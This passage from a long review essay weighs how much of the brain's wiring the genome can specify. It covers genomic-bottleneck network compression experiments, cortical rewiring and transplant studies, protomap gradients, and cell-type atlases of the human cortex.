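Here *X* is a table of which genes are active in which neurons, and *O* is a table of which gene products attract one another. Multiplying them gives a total attraction for every pair of neurons. *H* connects the pairs whose total is positive and leaves the rest unconnected, and *W* is the resulting wiring diagram. If one gene is active in a thousand neurons, another is active in a different thousand, and their products attract each other, one entry in *O* produces a million connections.

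Combinations of genes can distinguish billions of cells. Ten genes that are each on or off give 1,024 different labels, and 34 genes give 17 billion, enough for every neuron in the human cortex to have its own. The table of attractions between 34 genes has only 1,156 entries. But a list of which of the 34 genes are active in each of 16 billion neurons would take about 540 billion bits, or 90 times the genome's capacity, so the labels must also come from rules. A cell's position can determine its label, because the activity of many genes varies across developing tissue.

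Evidence from the cortex suggests that much of its wiring follows rules based on cell type. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies showing that whether two neurons connect depends on their types, not just on whether their fibres pass close to each other. Different types make different synaptic molecules. Similar patterns recur across cortical areas and mammals.

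Granier and colleagues illustrate the reduction with a model cortex of ten areas, each with ten types of cell and 100 neurons of each type. A table of all possible connections between its 10,000 neurons takes 100 million bits. Specifying only which of four kinds of connection links each pair of types in each pair of areas takes 20,000 bits. If every pair of areas also follows one of four standard blueprints, 1,000 bits are enough. (The paper prints larger totals, but its formulas give these values.) The last description doesn't grow when the number of neurons per type increases.

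A short rule may take a lot of work to carry out. One of Zador's examples is the one-sentence instruction to find the network that plays Go best, given the rules, which takes an enormous search to follow. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger makes a related point about embryos in Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*. Growing a brain takes far less information than describing the finished one bit by bit, but in his view nobody can predict the result from that information without letting the brain grow.

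### The gene shortage argument

The biologist Paul Ehrlich argued that the genome is too small to specify inborn behaviour, a problem he called a "gene shortage". Ehrlich and Feldman (2003), in *Genes and Cultures*, point out that humans have only about three times as many genes as fruit flies. Flies mostly eat and mate, while people also marry, set up charities, compose sonatas and commit genocide. Ehrlich and Feldman find it hard to credit all this to a few extra genes. They accept that genes build the brain, probably contribute to its size and flexibility, and control some general patterns, but they deny that genes can control individual choices or explain most differences in behaviour between people.

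The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks counting genes is the wrong approach. In *How can a small number of genes build a complex mental machine?* (2002), he compares the genome to a recipe rather than a blueprint. Each gene combines a template for a protein with regulatory DNA that determines when a cell makes that protein, so the gene acts like an if–then instruction in a computer program. Some proteins switch on other genes, whose proteins switch on still more. Marcus's example is pax-6, a gene that sets off a cascade of about 2,500 genes to build an eye. When the biologist Walter Gehring activated pax-6 on a fruit fly's antenna, the fly grew an extra eye there.

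Marcus developed this reply to Ehrlich in his book *The Birth of the Mind* (2004). He argues there that if self-assembly can produce an eye or a circulatory system without lessons from the environment, it might produce intricate brain circuits too. The analogy shows that genes can build complicated structures. But an eye is not a piece of knowledge, so the analogy doesn't settle whether genes build circuits for particular subjects in the human cortex.

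Indigo buntings, which navigate by the stars when they migrate, are a closer parallel. Stephen Emlen raised three groups of them in a planetarium. Birds that had never seen stars faced in random directions, while birds that had seen a normal sky oriented themselves normally. The third group grew up under a sky that rotated around the star Betelgeuse, and treated Betelgeuse as north. So the birds inherit a way of finding the centre of rotation and learn the stars from experience. The inherited mechanism is specific to one task, but it takes much less information to specify than a map of the stars.

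Ehrlich and Feldman anticipated part of this reply. They agree that a few genes could in theory produce millions of behaviours, much as one mountain stream can form a whole river delta. But they argue that behaviour would then be very stereotyped, and that it would be hard for evolution to alter one behaviour alone, just as changing the stream's flow cannot redirect a single channel of the delta. Most genes take part in several processes, so a mutation that improves one may damage another. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome also tend to spread together, whether or not both are useful.

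The claim about stereotyped behaviour fails for buntings, because an inborn mechanism that takes in information can produce different behaviour under different skies. The difficulty of changing one thing at a time is a better objection, but it limits how easily evolution can change a genome, not how much the genome can specify. Regulatory DNA reduces this difficulty, since a change there need not affect every tissue that uses the gene. Evidence from deer mice suggests that specific behaviours can change. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and Zador cites experiments in which young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dug like their biological parents.

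The evidence is weaker for monkeys' fear of snakes, which Shuvaev and colleagues mention as an inborn ability. Ehrlich and Feldman cite research indicating that primates largely learn this fear. They also cite Jared Diamond's observation that people in New Guinea, where a third or more of snake species are poisonous, show no sign of an innate fear of snakes.

### Compressing a trained network

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much skill can pass through a genomic bottleneck. They used artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A large network representing the brain performed a task, and a much smaller one representing the genome generated the large network's connection strengths. In the first experiment, each unit in the large network had a label of ten binary digits, comparable to the set of molecules on a neuron's surface.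 The small network took the labels of two units and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers ran it on every pair of units to build the large network.

In each round, the researchers briefly trained the large network on its task, then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths as closely as its size allowed. The large network started the next round from this imperfect copy. After 500 rounds, the researchers measured inborn ability by testing the copy on new examples without further training.

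The first task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The large network had 636,010 parameters (adjustable numbers) and got 98 per cent right after ordinary training. A small network with 1,973 parameters, a compression of 322 times, generated a large network that got 94 per cent right before any training. With only 613 parameters, a compression of 1,038 times, the score was 79 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the generated strengths among the connections, the initial score fell to chance, so the skill depended on how the strengths were arranged and not just on their overall mix.

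A harder test used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of aeroplanes, cats, cars and other subjects. A network with 1.4 million connection strengths, compressed 92-fold, scored 76 per cent before training, compared with 89 per cent after full training without compression. The researchers chose a design that already suits images, because it applies the same small filters at every position. The compression figure doesn't count the information in that design, although the design can be described briefly.

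The method also worked for behaviour guided by rewards. In the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million parameters kept almost all of its skill when compressed up to about 3,500-fold. In another task, making a simulated cheetah run, the compression was only 4.9-fold. Networks trained in the usual way often found odd solutions, such as sliding on the animal's back, while networks that had passed through a bottleneck learned ordinary running. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the compressed networks did badly at first but adapted faster than networks copied without compression.

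On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks started at a higher level of performance but did not learn faster. They improved along the same curve as a network that had reached that level by ordinary training. This did not match Zador's expectation that inborn wiring would help animals learn rapidly.

Transfer to new tasks gave mixed results. Networks compressed after training on handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than networks that began at random, as if they first had to unlearn the digits. Results were better when the team moved from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers. Copying the whole trained network cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, and the compressed version did equally well with 92 times fewer parameters. When the team transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 per cent correct after 3.2 passes, compared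 with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than a random start. The early layers seem to contain features common to many images, while the last ones are specific to the original categories. For a genome under similar pressure, general preparation for vision might therefore be more useful to carry than knowledge of particular objects, but the experiment used only a few sets of pictures.

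### Networks wired by simulated genes

Barabási and colleagues replaced the small network with the rule for matching molecules, and adjusted the simulated genes instead of the connections. Their first version saved hardly any space. A simple digit recogniser scored 93 per cent with ordinary training. With five genes, it scored more than 80 per cent using half as many parameters, and with nine, it matched the original score using 90 per cent as many. Nearly all of those parameters specified how active each gene was in each unit.

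In the second version, gene activity depended on position. The researchers placed the units on a grid and made each gene most active at one point, with its activity fading with distance. Each gene could then be described by three numbers, regardless of how many units there were. The simple recogniser exceeded 80 per cent accuracy with less than 2 per cent of its original parameters. A larger network did so with roughly 150 parameters, about one four-thousandth of its original number.

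That figure partly reflects how easy the task is. For comparison, the researchers built networks from fixed random patterns and adjusted only how those patterns combined. For the larger network, this did about as well as the simulated genes with the same number of parameters. Evidently, a network can learn to classify handwritten digits with few adjustable numbers under several kinds of rule. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, the genetic rule scored 52.5 per cent and an ordinary network with as many parameters scored 50.6 per cent. The advantage was small, and both scores were modest.

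Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, studied memory instead of images, using a network that grew by copying. One module of 20 to 80 units learned to track the last two digits in a stream of zeros and ones, for example by reporting whether their sum was odd or even. The researchers then added copies of the module one at a time, each responsible for a longer stretch of digits. The wiring inside the copies stayed fixed, but earlier work had shown that simply duplicating the links between modules failed.

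In one version of the experiment, the team trained those links directly. With 80 units in each module, every pair of neighbouring modules needed 6,400 connection strengths. In the other version, a small network generated all the links. It needed almost the same number of parameters as the team added modules, and the resulting networks solved tasks as difficult as those the directly trained networks solved. When the modules were small, the generated links also withstood random disturbances better. The generated links were similar from one module to the next, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.90, while the directly trained links were almost unrelated.

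This gives some support to Hawkins's idea that a brain can gain abilities by making more copies of a circuit, provided that something also adjusts the connections between the copies. Here, a short generating rule was enough to adjust them, but the networks were not fully skilled at the start because the connections that read out the answers still needed training.

### Natural selection and compact code

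These simulations show that a short code can hold a surprising amount of skill, but they do not model how evolution would find such a code. All three teams used gradient descent, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Natural selection works only through differences in how many offspring organisms leave. Shuvaev and colleagues also admit that their procedure is Lamarckian, since what the large network learns in one round alters the genome for the next. They suggest that ordinary evolution could have a similar effect if animals that are quicker to learn a useful behaviour leave more offspring, so that the behaviour gradually becomes inborn, but they did not test how long this would take. None of the teams showed that real brains compress their wiring in this way.

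The size of the codes still matters for the timescale argument. At the common precision of 32 bits per parameter, the small network behind the 94 per cent score on digits takes about 63,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes. Even at two bits per changed letter, the candidate changes on the human line come to 34 kilobytes, about four times as much. The comparison is loose, because recognising digits is easy and many of those DNA changes probably affect growth or do nothing. But a few tens of kilobytes could hold some inborn content if development can unpack it, and human ancestors already had a developmental system that built brains from compact instructions. Bostrom's argument therefore needs evidence about what the added information does, because even a small amount could matter.

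Granier and colleagues came closer to natural selection by searching without gradients. They defined two types of artificial neuron and two kinds of connection, then let a program try different wirings between the types. In each generation, the program kept the best wiring and randomly changed it to produce others. On a small classification task, the search found a circuit that carries out a form of backpropagation, the learning method that Bostrom discussed. In a larger network, the same circuit reached 96 per cent accuracy after training. The researchers had designed the neurons and connections with backpropagation in mind and fixed the order of the areas, so the search had far fewer possibilities to explore than evolution did. The code it found specified how to learn but contained no knowledge of the task, whereas the small networks of Shuvaev and colleagues specified the skill itself.

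## Experiments on whether cortical areas are wired before experience

A genome could use its limited capacity to specify skills or only a way of learning them, and simulations cannot show which of these happened in human evolution. Experiments on developing brains are more direct evidence. The 180 or so areas in each hemisphere of the human neocortex differ in their connections and in the work they do. Measured as the length of a description, the inborn design of the whole sheet is roughly

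shared circuit + layout of the areas + special design of each area.

Content-specific wiring would be one of the special designs. Bostrom thought these designs were minor, mainly because of experiments in which one part of the cortex took over the function of another.

### Visual input to the auditory cortex

Sensory signals reach the cortex through the thalamus, a cluster of relay stations deep in the brain. One station passes signals from the eyes to the primary visual cortex, and another from the ears to the primary auditory cortex. In newborn ferrets, the fibres from the thalamus have not yet grown into the cortical layers, so experimenters can change which signals an area will receive before any arrive.

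Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted visual input to the auditory cortex in the 1988 study that Bostrom cited. *Do cortical areas emerge from a protocortex?* (O'Leary, 1989) describes the surgery. The team removed the structures that the retina normally connects to and the structure that normally sends input to the auditory thalamus. Fibres from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus, which relayed visual signals to the auditory cortex along its usual route. Neurons there came to respond to visual stimuli much as neurons in the visual cortex do. A similar operation on hamsters sent visual input to the cortex for touch and had a similar result.

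Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, examined the rewired ferret cortex in more detail. Each neuron in the primary visual cortex responds best to edges at a particular angle. In ferrets, neurons that prefer the same angle lie together in patches, and patches for different angles meet at points like the vanes of a pinwheel. The researchers showed striped patterns to adult ferrets and recorded which parts of the cortex responded. In four rewired animals, the auditory cortex had patches and pinwheels, and its neurons were as selective for angle as those in normal visual cortex. In two normal ferrets, the stripes produced no measurable activity in the auditory cortex.

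The new map was less orderly than the one in normal visual cortex, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5, and its patches were larger. Connections within the cortex had changed too. When Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer at one spot, the connected cells formed about 12 patches in both the visual cortex and the rewired auditory cortex, but only four in normal auditory cortex. The surgeons had not touched these connections, so the visual activity must have altered them.

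Sur's group also tested what the ferrets perceived by rewiring one side of the brain and training them to respond differently to lights and sounds. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for light. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, point out that this ability depended on the auditory cortex. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex largely abolished the response to light, while destroying the visual part of the thalamus made no significant difference. The ferrets could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones through this pathway, although their vision was less sharp than normal.

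This is strong evidence that the inborn design of the primary auditory cortex is not very specific to sound, although that design could still require a lot of genetic information. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* reports that the rewired area represented the two dimensions of the retina instead of the usual single dimension of sound frequency. But the layout of this map depended partly on fibres from the thalamus that kept the arrangement typical of hearing.

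### Transplanted cortex and extra whiskers

In a 1991 study that Bostrom also cited, Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary moved the tissue instead of the input. They transplanted visual cortex from rat embryos into the touch region of newborn rats' cortex, and the transplants developed barrels. Barrels are clusters of cells and incoming fibres that each correspond to one whisker, and in rats and mice they are found in the cortex for touch but not in visual cortex. Bostrom took the result to mean that visual cortex can take over functions of the cortex for touch, but the barrels showed only that the transplanted tissue could organise itself around touch fibres, not that the rats could feel with it.

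O'Leary had already argued that the developing cortex is a "protocortex", a fairly uniform sheet whose areas become distinct mainly under the influence of incoming fibres. In newborn rats, for instance, neurons all over the neocortex send fibres towards the spinal cord, but later only those in the areas for touch and movement keep them. He also described mice bred to have extra whiskers, in which each extra whisker gains a barrel in the cortex if enough nerve fibres serve it.

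The extra barrels show how a brain can develop with less genetic information. A mutation that adds a whisker does not need a second mutation to add the matching piece of cortex, because the incoming fibres supply the pattern. More generally, changes to a sense organ can reorganise the cortex without adding anything to the cortex's inborn design.

### Blindness and early brain damage

For evidence from people, Bostrom cited *Functional relevance of cross-modal plasticity in blind humans* (Cohen and colleagues, 1997). Earlier scans had shown that Braille reading activates the visual cortex of people who have been blind from an early age, but activity alone does not show that the area contributes to reading. Cohen and colleagues therefore disrupted the visual cortex with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends brief magnetic pulses through the skull. According to Makin and Krakauer, pulses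 to the back of the head doubled Braille reading errors compared with pulses aimed into the air.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Ptito, Fumal and colleagues (2008), in *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers*, found that single pulses over the occipital cortex made some blind people feel touches on their fingers, while sighted people saw only flashes. A skilled Braille reader, blind from birth, reportedly lost the ability to read suddenly after damage to the visual cortex on both sides.

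However, magnetic pulses also affect tissue outside the target, so Makin and Krakauer do not accept that the pulses identify what the primary visual cortex contributes. They also find it suspicious that disrupting visual cortex impaired Braille reading more than disrupting the cortex for the reading hand. Stimulation at the back of the head also impairs blind people's ability to produce a verb that suits a given noun, and most of the resulting errors concern meaning. The stimulation could therefore have impaired Braille reading by disrupting language instead of touch. Using visual cortex for language would be even more surprising, but it would not show that this area had taken over the processing of touch.

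Bostrom's remaining evidence was that children can often compensate for even extensive damage to the cortex. This is too optimistic about strokes around the time of birth. Makin and Krakauer report that most people who had such strokes have lifelong disabilities, which may affect movement, thought or other behaviour. Language is a partial exception, since some children develop it normally after losing tissue in the left hemisphere, which usually handles most language processing. Scans of these children show language activity in the corresponding areas on the right.

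Those areas are already active during language tasks in most healthy people, though less so than areas on the left, and some healthy people rely on them more. Recovery after an early lesion therefore shows that the brain has a spare copy of whatever the damaged area needed. That copy could come from a general learning mechanism or from an inborn design that development builds on both sides. Specifying a mirrored copy takes almost no extra genetic information, so lesion studies are poor evidence of how much genetic information specifies the brain.

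### Quartz and Sejnowski's constructivism

Bostrom took his general conclusion from Quartz and Sejnowski's *The neural basis of cognitive development* (1997). After considering the transplants, the rewired animals and studies of how neurons migrate in the embryo, they concluded that the cortex is "largely equipotential at early stages", meaning that most of its parts could take on most of its work. They did not regard it as a blank slate, since all regions might share a basic circuit and the same cell types. But they held that each area gets its special properties from differences in incoming activity rather than from predispositions in the tissue.

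Quartz and Sejnowski also used this to answer an argument from learning theory. A flexible learner, which considers many possible solutions, needs an impractical number of examples. Limiting it to a few solutions makes learning faster, but only if those few are well chosen. Many cognitive scientists concluded that evolution must have built in the right limits, such as a universal grammar. Quartz and Sejnowski proposed instead that the brain starts with limited circuits and adds to them in response to its input. Activity guides the growth of dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals, so the range of things a child can represent expands to suit the problem.

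They cited the long duration of this growth as evidence. Dendrites of some neurons in the human frontal cortex grow to more than 30 times their length at birth, mostly after the age of two, and those in one of the language areas reach their mature form only after six to eight years. Slow growth gives experience an opportunity to shape the cortex, but it does not show that experience supplies the design, since adult teeth also appear years after birth and their growth is not learned.

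*Radical empiricism is not constructive*, a commentary published with the article, argued that a brain built as the theory describes could not act, and that the article's computational arguments were often wrong. The first objection has some force, because an animal with only a flexible cortex would have no reason to do one thing instead of another, but it matters less if the necessary drives lie in other parts of the brain. A more direct problem for Quartz and Sejnowski is that cortical areas start to differ before much sensory input reaches them.

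### Areas that differ before input arrives

The neuroscientist Pasko Rakic proposed in 1988 that the dividing cells that produce cortical neurons already form a "protomap" of the future areas. On this view, the place where a neuron originates roughly determines which area it will belong to, and incoming fibres later refine the map.

Genes provide such addresses through gradients. A gene's product may be abundant at one edge of the cortical sheet and become scarcer towards the other, and the levels of two or more products can together mark a position. *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits* reports that two of these genes, *Emx2* and *Pax6*, have opposite gradients before fibres from the thalamus arrive. In mice without *Emx2*, areas towards the front and side of the cortex expand, those towards the back and middle shrink, and the thalamic fibres shift to match. Mice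 without *Pax6* show the opposite change in the areas.

The human cortex is also organised early. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* (2025) mapped which genes were active in individual cells of fetal cortex from mid to late pregnancy. Layers and borders between areas appeared in gene activity months before they became visible in the tissue.

These findings count against a completely uniform protocortex, but laying out distinct areas need not take much genetic information. Specifying the centre of each of 180 areas to within one per cent of the length and width of the cortical sheet would take about 13 bits per area, or 2,400 bits (300 bytes) in all. The real layout may take less, since a few gradients can position many areas at once. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* also infers that most of the layout is old, because the sensory areas have consistent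 positions across mammals. The information for placing those areas is therefore mostly inherited from earlier mammals rather than newly added.

Experiments that remove input partly support both views. O'Leary describes macaques that had lost both eyes halfway through fetal development. The visual part of their thalamus had half the normal number of neurons, and their primary visual cortex was smaller than normal. The remaining area still had its typical layers and chemical markers, although it had never received signals from working eyes. But a strip of tissue that would normally have belonged to it took on the appearance and connections of the neighbouring area. The tissue therefore had some tendency to become visual cortex without vision, but the number of incoming fibres affected how much of it did.

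More recent experiments add to the evidence that fibres from the thalamus influence cortical areas. The commentary *Two gradients, one cortex* describes how Tsyporin and colleagues deleted either of two genes that the cortex needs for its connections with the thalamus. Without those connections, gene activity typical of sensory areas disappeared and activity typical of association areas spread. The commentary concludes that these fibres induce the sensory pattern of gene activity. But the deleted genes also act within the cortex, so the missing fibres may not explain the whole effect.

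Even if the thalamus determines much of what a cortical area becomes, the pattern can still be innate. *Development of the early fetal human thalamus* found that the human thalamus has a protomap, with some genes already restricted to particular regions 10 to 14 weeks after conception. An experiment showing that cortex is flexible may therefore show only that the patterning information is outside the cortex. The ferret experiments have this limitation, because the retina and thalamus that sent input to the auditory cortex were products of inherited development.

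### Circuits that form without experience

Some ordered connections form before the senses work. In rats, fibres from the thalamus reach the touch area of the cortex in their normal arrangement shortly after birth, apparently before the earlier relays in the pathway start working. *Development of Cortical Sensory Maps* cites this as evidence that roughly normal maps do not depend on the state of the sense organ. Sharma and colleagues mention that in the visual cortex, fibres carrying signals from the left and right eyes can form separate columns even if the retinas have provided no input since an early stage.

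Other properties of the same cortex do require experience. Osikpa and Nielsen (2026), in *Investigating the role of visual experience in the development of different functions*, note that ferrets need to see to develop neurons selective for the direction of motion. Selectivity for the angle of an edge appears earlier. Two properties of the same neurons can therefore have different origins, so there is no single answer to whether the visual cortex is innate.

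Raising an animal in the dark removes visual experience but not activity in the visual system. Before the eyes work, waves of spontaneous activity spread across the retina. Neighbouring cells fire at nearly the same time and distant ones do not, so Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, can sharpen a map of the retina in the brain. Inherited processes produce both the waves and the learning rule, so the resulting wiring is innate even though it arises by a kind of learning. An experimenter must also block the waves to find out what forms without any activity.

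Blocking neural activity cannot show where the information for a circuit comes from. If the circuit fails to develop, the activity may have carried the pattern, or the neurons may have needed some activity to stay healthy. Sharma and colleagues therefore chose rewiring, which leaves the cortex active but changes the pattern of activity. A matching change in the circuit then shows that activity helped to determine the circuit's form.

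### How orientation columns organise themselves

Orientation columns are patches of visual cortex whose neurons respond most strongly to lines at the same angle. They show how an elaborate pattern can arise without an instruction for each connection. At first, accidents of growth give each neuron a slight preference for some angle. Neurons excite their close neighbours and, in typical models, inhibit those somewhat further away. When a neuron fires, the inputs active at that moment grow stronger (Hebb's rule). Close neighbours tend to fire together, so they come to prefer similar angles, while neurons at the inhibiting distance come to prefer different ones. In this way, small patches that formed by chance grow until they meet.

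A simple model of the early stage is

change in *z*(*x*) = Σ *M*(|*x* − *y*|) *z*(*y*).

Here *z*(*x*) is an arrow representing the preferred angle at point *x* and the strength of that preference, and the sum runs over all other points *y*. *M* is positive at short distances and negative at longer ones. Patterns whose spacing fits *M* grow fastest and others fade, so the range of excitation and inhibition determines the width of the patches. Chance determines each patch's exact position. In a fuller model, limits on synapse strength stop the growth.

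Two distances and two strengths describe *M* in this model. At ten bits each, these four numbers take 40 bits, whereas a list of the preferred angles of a million neurons, to the nearest ten degrees, would take 4.2 million bits. The 40 bits exclude the description of the neurons, synapses and learning rule, but many other maps could use the same machinery.

Experiments have produced similar patterns under conditions for which natural selection cannot have prepared the animals. Margaret Law and Martha Constantine-Paton studied tadpoles with a grafted third eye. Fibres from the extra eye competed with those from a normal eye for space in the brain and formed stripes like the columns for the two eyes in cats and monkeys. The pinwheels in the auditory cortex of rewired ferrets are another example.

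Comparisons between species also support self-organisation. In the Max Planck Society's *The living fossils of brain evolution*, Fred Wolf's team reports that orientation columns follow the same geometric rules in mammalian lineages that evolved large brains separately. Based on simulations and calculations, the team attributes the shared rules to self-organisation in large networks. Mammals lighter than about 100 grams seem to lack the columns, and in mice, neurons with different orientation preferences are mixed together. As brains evolved to be larger, the number of columns increased but the rules of their arrangement stayed the same, which fits Hawkins's picture of copying.

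Wolf's group infers from this that the tiny ancestors of modern mammals also lacked orientation columns. If so, enlargement alone may have produced a new kind of order, with few changes to the genome. But this example comes from vision, and the team did not show that language or reasoning arose in the same way. An orientation map is easy to produce by self-organisation because it is repetitive. A circuit containing arbitrary facts, such as which berries are poisonous, could not arise from a few distances and strengths.

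### Areas for faces and words

Adults usually have a patch of cortex on the underside of the brain that responds more to faces than to other objects, and literate adults have one nearby that responds to written words. Each lies in almost the same place in different people. Writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people could not read until recently, so selection cannot have built an area for it. The word area must owe its position to features that the cortex already had, so a consistent position does not by itself show that an area's content is inborn.

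Some connections between cortical areas are probably present at birth. Jin Li, Zeynep Saygin and colleagues reported in 2020 that in newborns, the area that later responds to written words already had stronger links with language areas than neighbouring regions did, as measured by how closely their activity rose and fell together. Frederik Kamps and colleagues found in the same year that the regions that later respond to faces already formed one network in newborns, separate from the regions that later respond to places. In newborn macaques, Michael Arcaro and Margaret Livingstone found an ordered map of the visual field that extended into the regions where face patches later develop.

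Livingstone's group then raised macaques without letting them see faces, with caretakers wearing welding masks. The monkeys developed patches that responded to hands, but not normal face patches. This does not rule out an inborn face circuit, which might have deteriorated from lack of use. But together with the map found in newborns, it suggests that evolution supplied connections arranged in a way that suits learning faces, and that much of the detail came from seeing them.

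Some brain regions that respond to visual input in sighted people evidently have a similar role in blind people. Makin and Krakauer describe a region that responds when sighted people see body parts and when blind people explore hands by touch. In another study, sounds from different categories of object produced a pattern of activity in blind people's visual cortex that resembled the pattern for pictures of those categories in sighted people. These results do not show that the knowledge is inborn, because blind people have a lifetime of experience with hands and with the sounds that objects make.

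### New functions or latent ones

Makin and Krakauer use cases like these to argue that scientists have greatly overstated plasticity. They accept that experience strengthens and weakens connections, but deny that it gives a cortical area a new function, which would require a new input, a new computation and an effect on behaviour. They think apparent takeovers, even those in early life, reveal capacities that the area already had.

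One experiment they reinterpret is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's classic study of kittens. After one eye had been closed for the first months of life, nearly all neurons in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye. Most of these neurons would have responded to both eyes in a normal kitten, so an existing input had only become stronger, although textbooks often describe the result as one eye taking over the other's territory. Maps exaggerate the change because they usually colour each point by its strongest input. A point that responds 51 per cent to the left eye and 49 per cent to the right changes colour entirely if those percentages switch.

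Studies of deaf cats show more clearly which properties of an area can change. In one study, three cats deaf from birth were better than three hearing cats at detecting motion and at locating lights near the edge of their vision. Researchers then temporarily deactivated small parts of the auditory cortex by cooling them. Cooling an area that normally helps to locate sounds removed the advantage in locating lights, while cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on vision. The first area had therefore kept its role in locating things but applied it to another sense. In a related area, some neurons respond to light even in hearing cats.

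Deprived areas also keep much of their original capacity. After surgeons remove dense cataracts present since birth, even children as old as 12 can see something immediately and experience some common visual illusions. Enough light may have passed through the cataracts to help the visual cortex develop, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that unused visual cortex becomes fully committed to other functions.

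The argument is less convincing for the rewired ferrets. Makin and Krakauer concede that the auditory cortex gained a new input and a new physiological response, but object that the behavioural test required only the detection of light, which might be a general ability. The ferrets could also distinguish stripe widths, which suggests they did more than detect light, although nobody tested whether they used the new map of angles. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* shows that some neurons in normal ferrets' auditory cortex respond to light, but this does not explain why the connections within the rewired area became more like those of visual cortex. Calling the result latent also makes little difference to the amount of inborn information, since the latent capacity was general and vision put it to use.

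This part of the critique therefore supports Bostrom's argument. If auditory cortex can process vision because the two areas perform similar operations, as Sur's group itself suggested, then one description of the circuit may cover both. The evidence that areas keep their roles, such as locating things or recognising bodies, counts against his view that cortical areas are largely interchangeable. But those roles might depend on where an area's fibres come from and go to, which can take little information to specify. A table showing whether each of 180 areas connects to each of the others would have 32,220 yes-or-no entries, or about 4 kilobytes, most of it presumably inherited from earlier primates.

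All the rewiring and transplant experiments described here used primary sensory areas, which resemble one another. Makin and Krakauer point out that nobody knows what would have happened if Sur's group had sent visual input to the prefrontal cortex, which lacks some of the features those areas share. The association areas, whose connections are more extensive in humans than in chimpanzees, therefore remain largely untested by this method.

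## Whether inborn content lies mainly outside the neocortex

Rewiring experiments have hardly tested the association areas, but researchers can now compare the cells there with those in the sensory areas. They can also compare the cortex with the older structures beneath it, which some researchers think contain most of the brain's inborn content.

### Mountcastle's common circuit

In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle recorded from the touch cortex of cats and found that neurons directly above and below one another respond to the same patch of skin. He called these vertical groups columns. In 1978 he proposed that much the same column repeats across the whole neocortex, and that areas do different work mainly because they connect differently to the rest of the brain.

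Bostrom cited Edward White's book *Cortical Circuits* (1989) as evidence that regions of the cortex are alike, and added that they are especially alike in infants.

Nobody claims that the areas are identical. *Evolution of the neocortex*, a discussion on Numenta's forum, quotes Hawkins as saying that a common algorithm "doesn't mean there are no variations" and that the question is how much the areas share. It also distinguishes changing a program's settings, such as how fast it learns, from replacing the program. If each of 180 areas had its own ten-bit values for 20 settings, the settings would take 4.5 kilobytes of genetic information, whereas a separate program for each area could take far more.

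### Cell types across the human cortex

An active gene produces RNA, so the RNA in a cell's nucleus shows which genes the cell is using. Researchers sequence the RNA of many nuclei and use a computer to sort the nuclei into clusters with similar gene activity. They treat each cluster as a candidate cell type.

In *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (2023), Jorstad, Close and colleagues analysed more than 1.1 million nuclei from eight areas of human cortex, four of them association areas. All 24 broad subclasses of cell appeared in every area. Even the primary motor cortex, which has no visible fourth layer, contained neurons typical of that layer. At the finest level of classification, each area had between 120 and 142 cell types.

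The areas differed much more in the proportions of neuron subclasses than in which subclasses they had. Layer 4 neurons made up 3 per cent of the excitatory neurons in one area and 30 per cent in another. The share of one group of neurons with long fibres to targets outside the cerebrum ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Many proportions changed gradually from the front of the cortex to the back, as expected if areas differ in settings. The primary visual cortex was the main exception. It had several types that the other seven areas lacked, and its ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons was more than double theirs.

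*Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality* (Palmer, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 1.7 million nuclei to find the same 24 cell subclasses in nine areas, and sorted them into 120 types. Within subclasses, one statistical method found 4,101 differences in gene activity that set one area apart from the others, and a more sensitive method found 21,234. The visual cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface near the front, accounted for most of the 4,101. Genes that guide growing nerve fibres were more common among these differences than expected by chance, so some of the differences may well affect wiring.

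These are adult brains, however, and experience may have produced some of the differences. Only 5 to 15 per cent of the genes that marked a region in the adults also marked it during development. In mice, *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity* (2024) reports that the mix of cell types in a sample can predict which cortical area it came from, but that removing both eyes at birth shifted the mix in the visual areas.

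Cortical areas also differ more clearly early in life than Bostrom's remark about infants suggests. According to *Cortical Cartography*, a 2021 review, many areas have distinct gene activity in the developing cortex and become more alike with age, except for two at opposite ends of the sheet. This makes sense if much of the early difference comes from genes that lay out the areas and then become less active.

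The atlases support a loose form of Mountcastle's hypothesis, in which areas of the neocortex share a common set of cell types in varying proportions, and a few types occur only in particular areas. They do not show that the shared cells form the same circuits everywhere.

### Human cortex and ape cortex

If the human line had added elaborate new circuits to the cortex, new types of neuron would be one likely sign. Jorstad, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features*, looked for them in the middle temporal gyrus, a region at the side of the brain that humans use to understand language. They compared more than 570,000 nuclei from humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets, and found 57 cell types that all five species share after about 38 million years of separate evolution.

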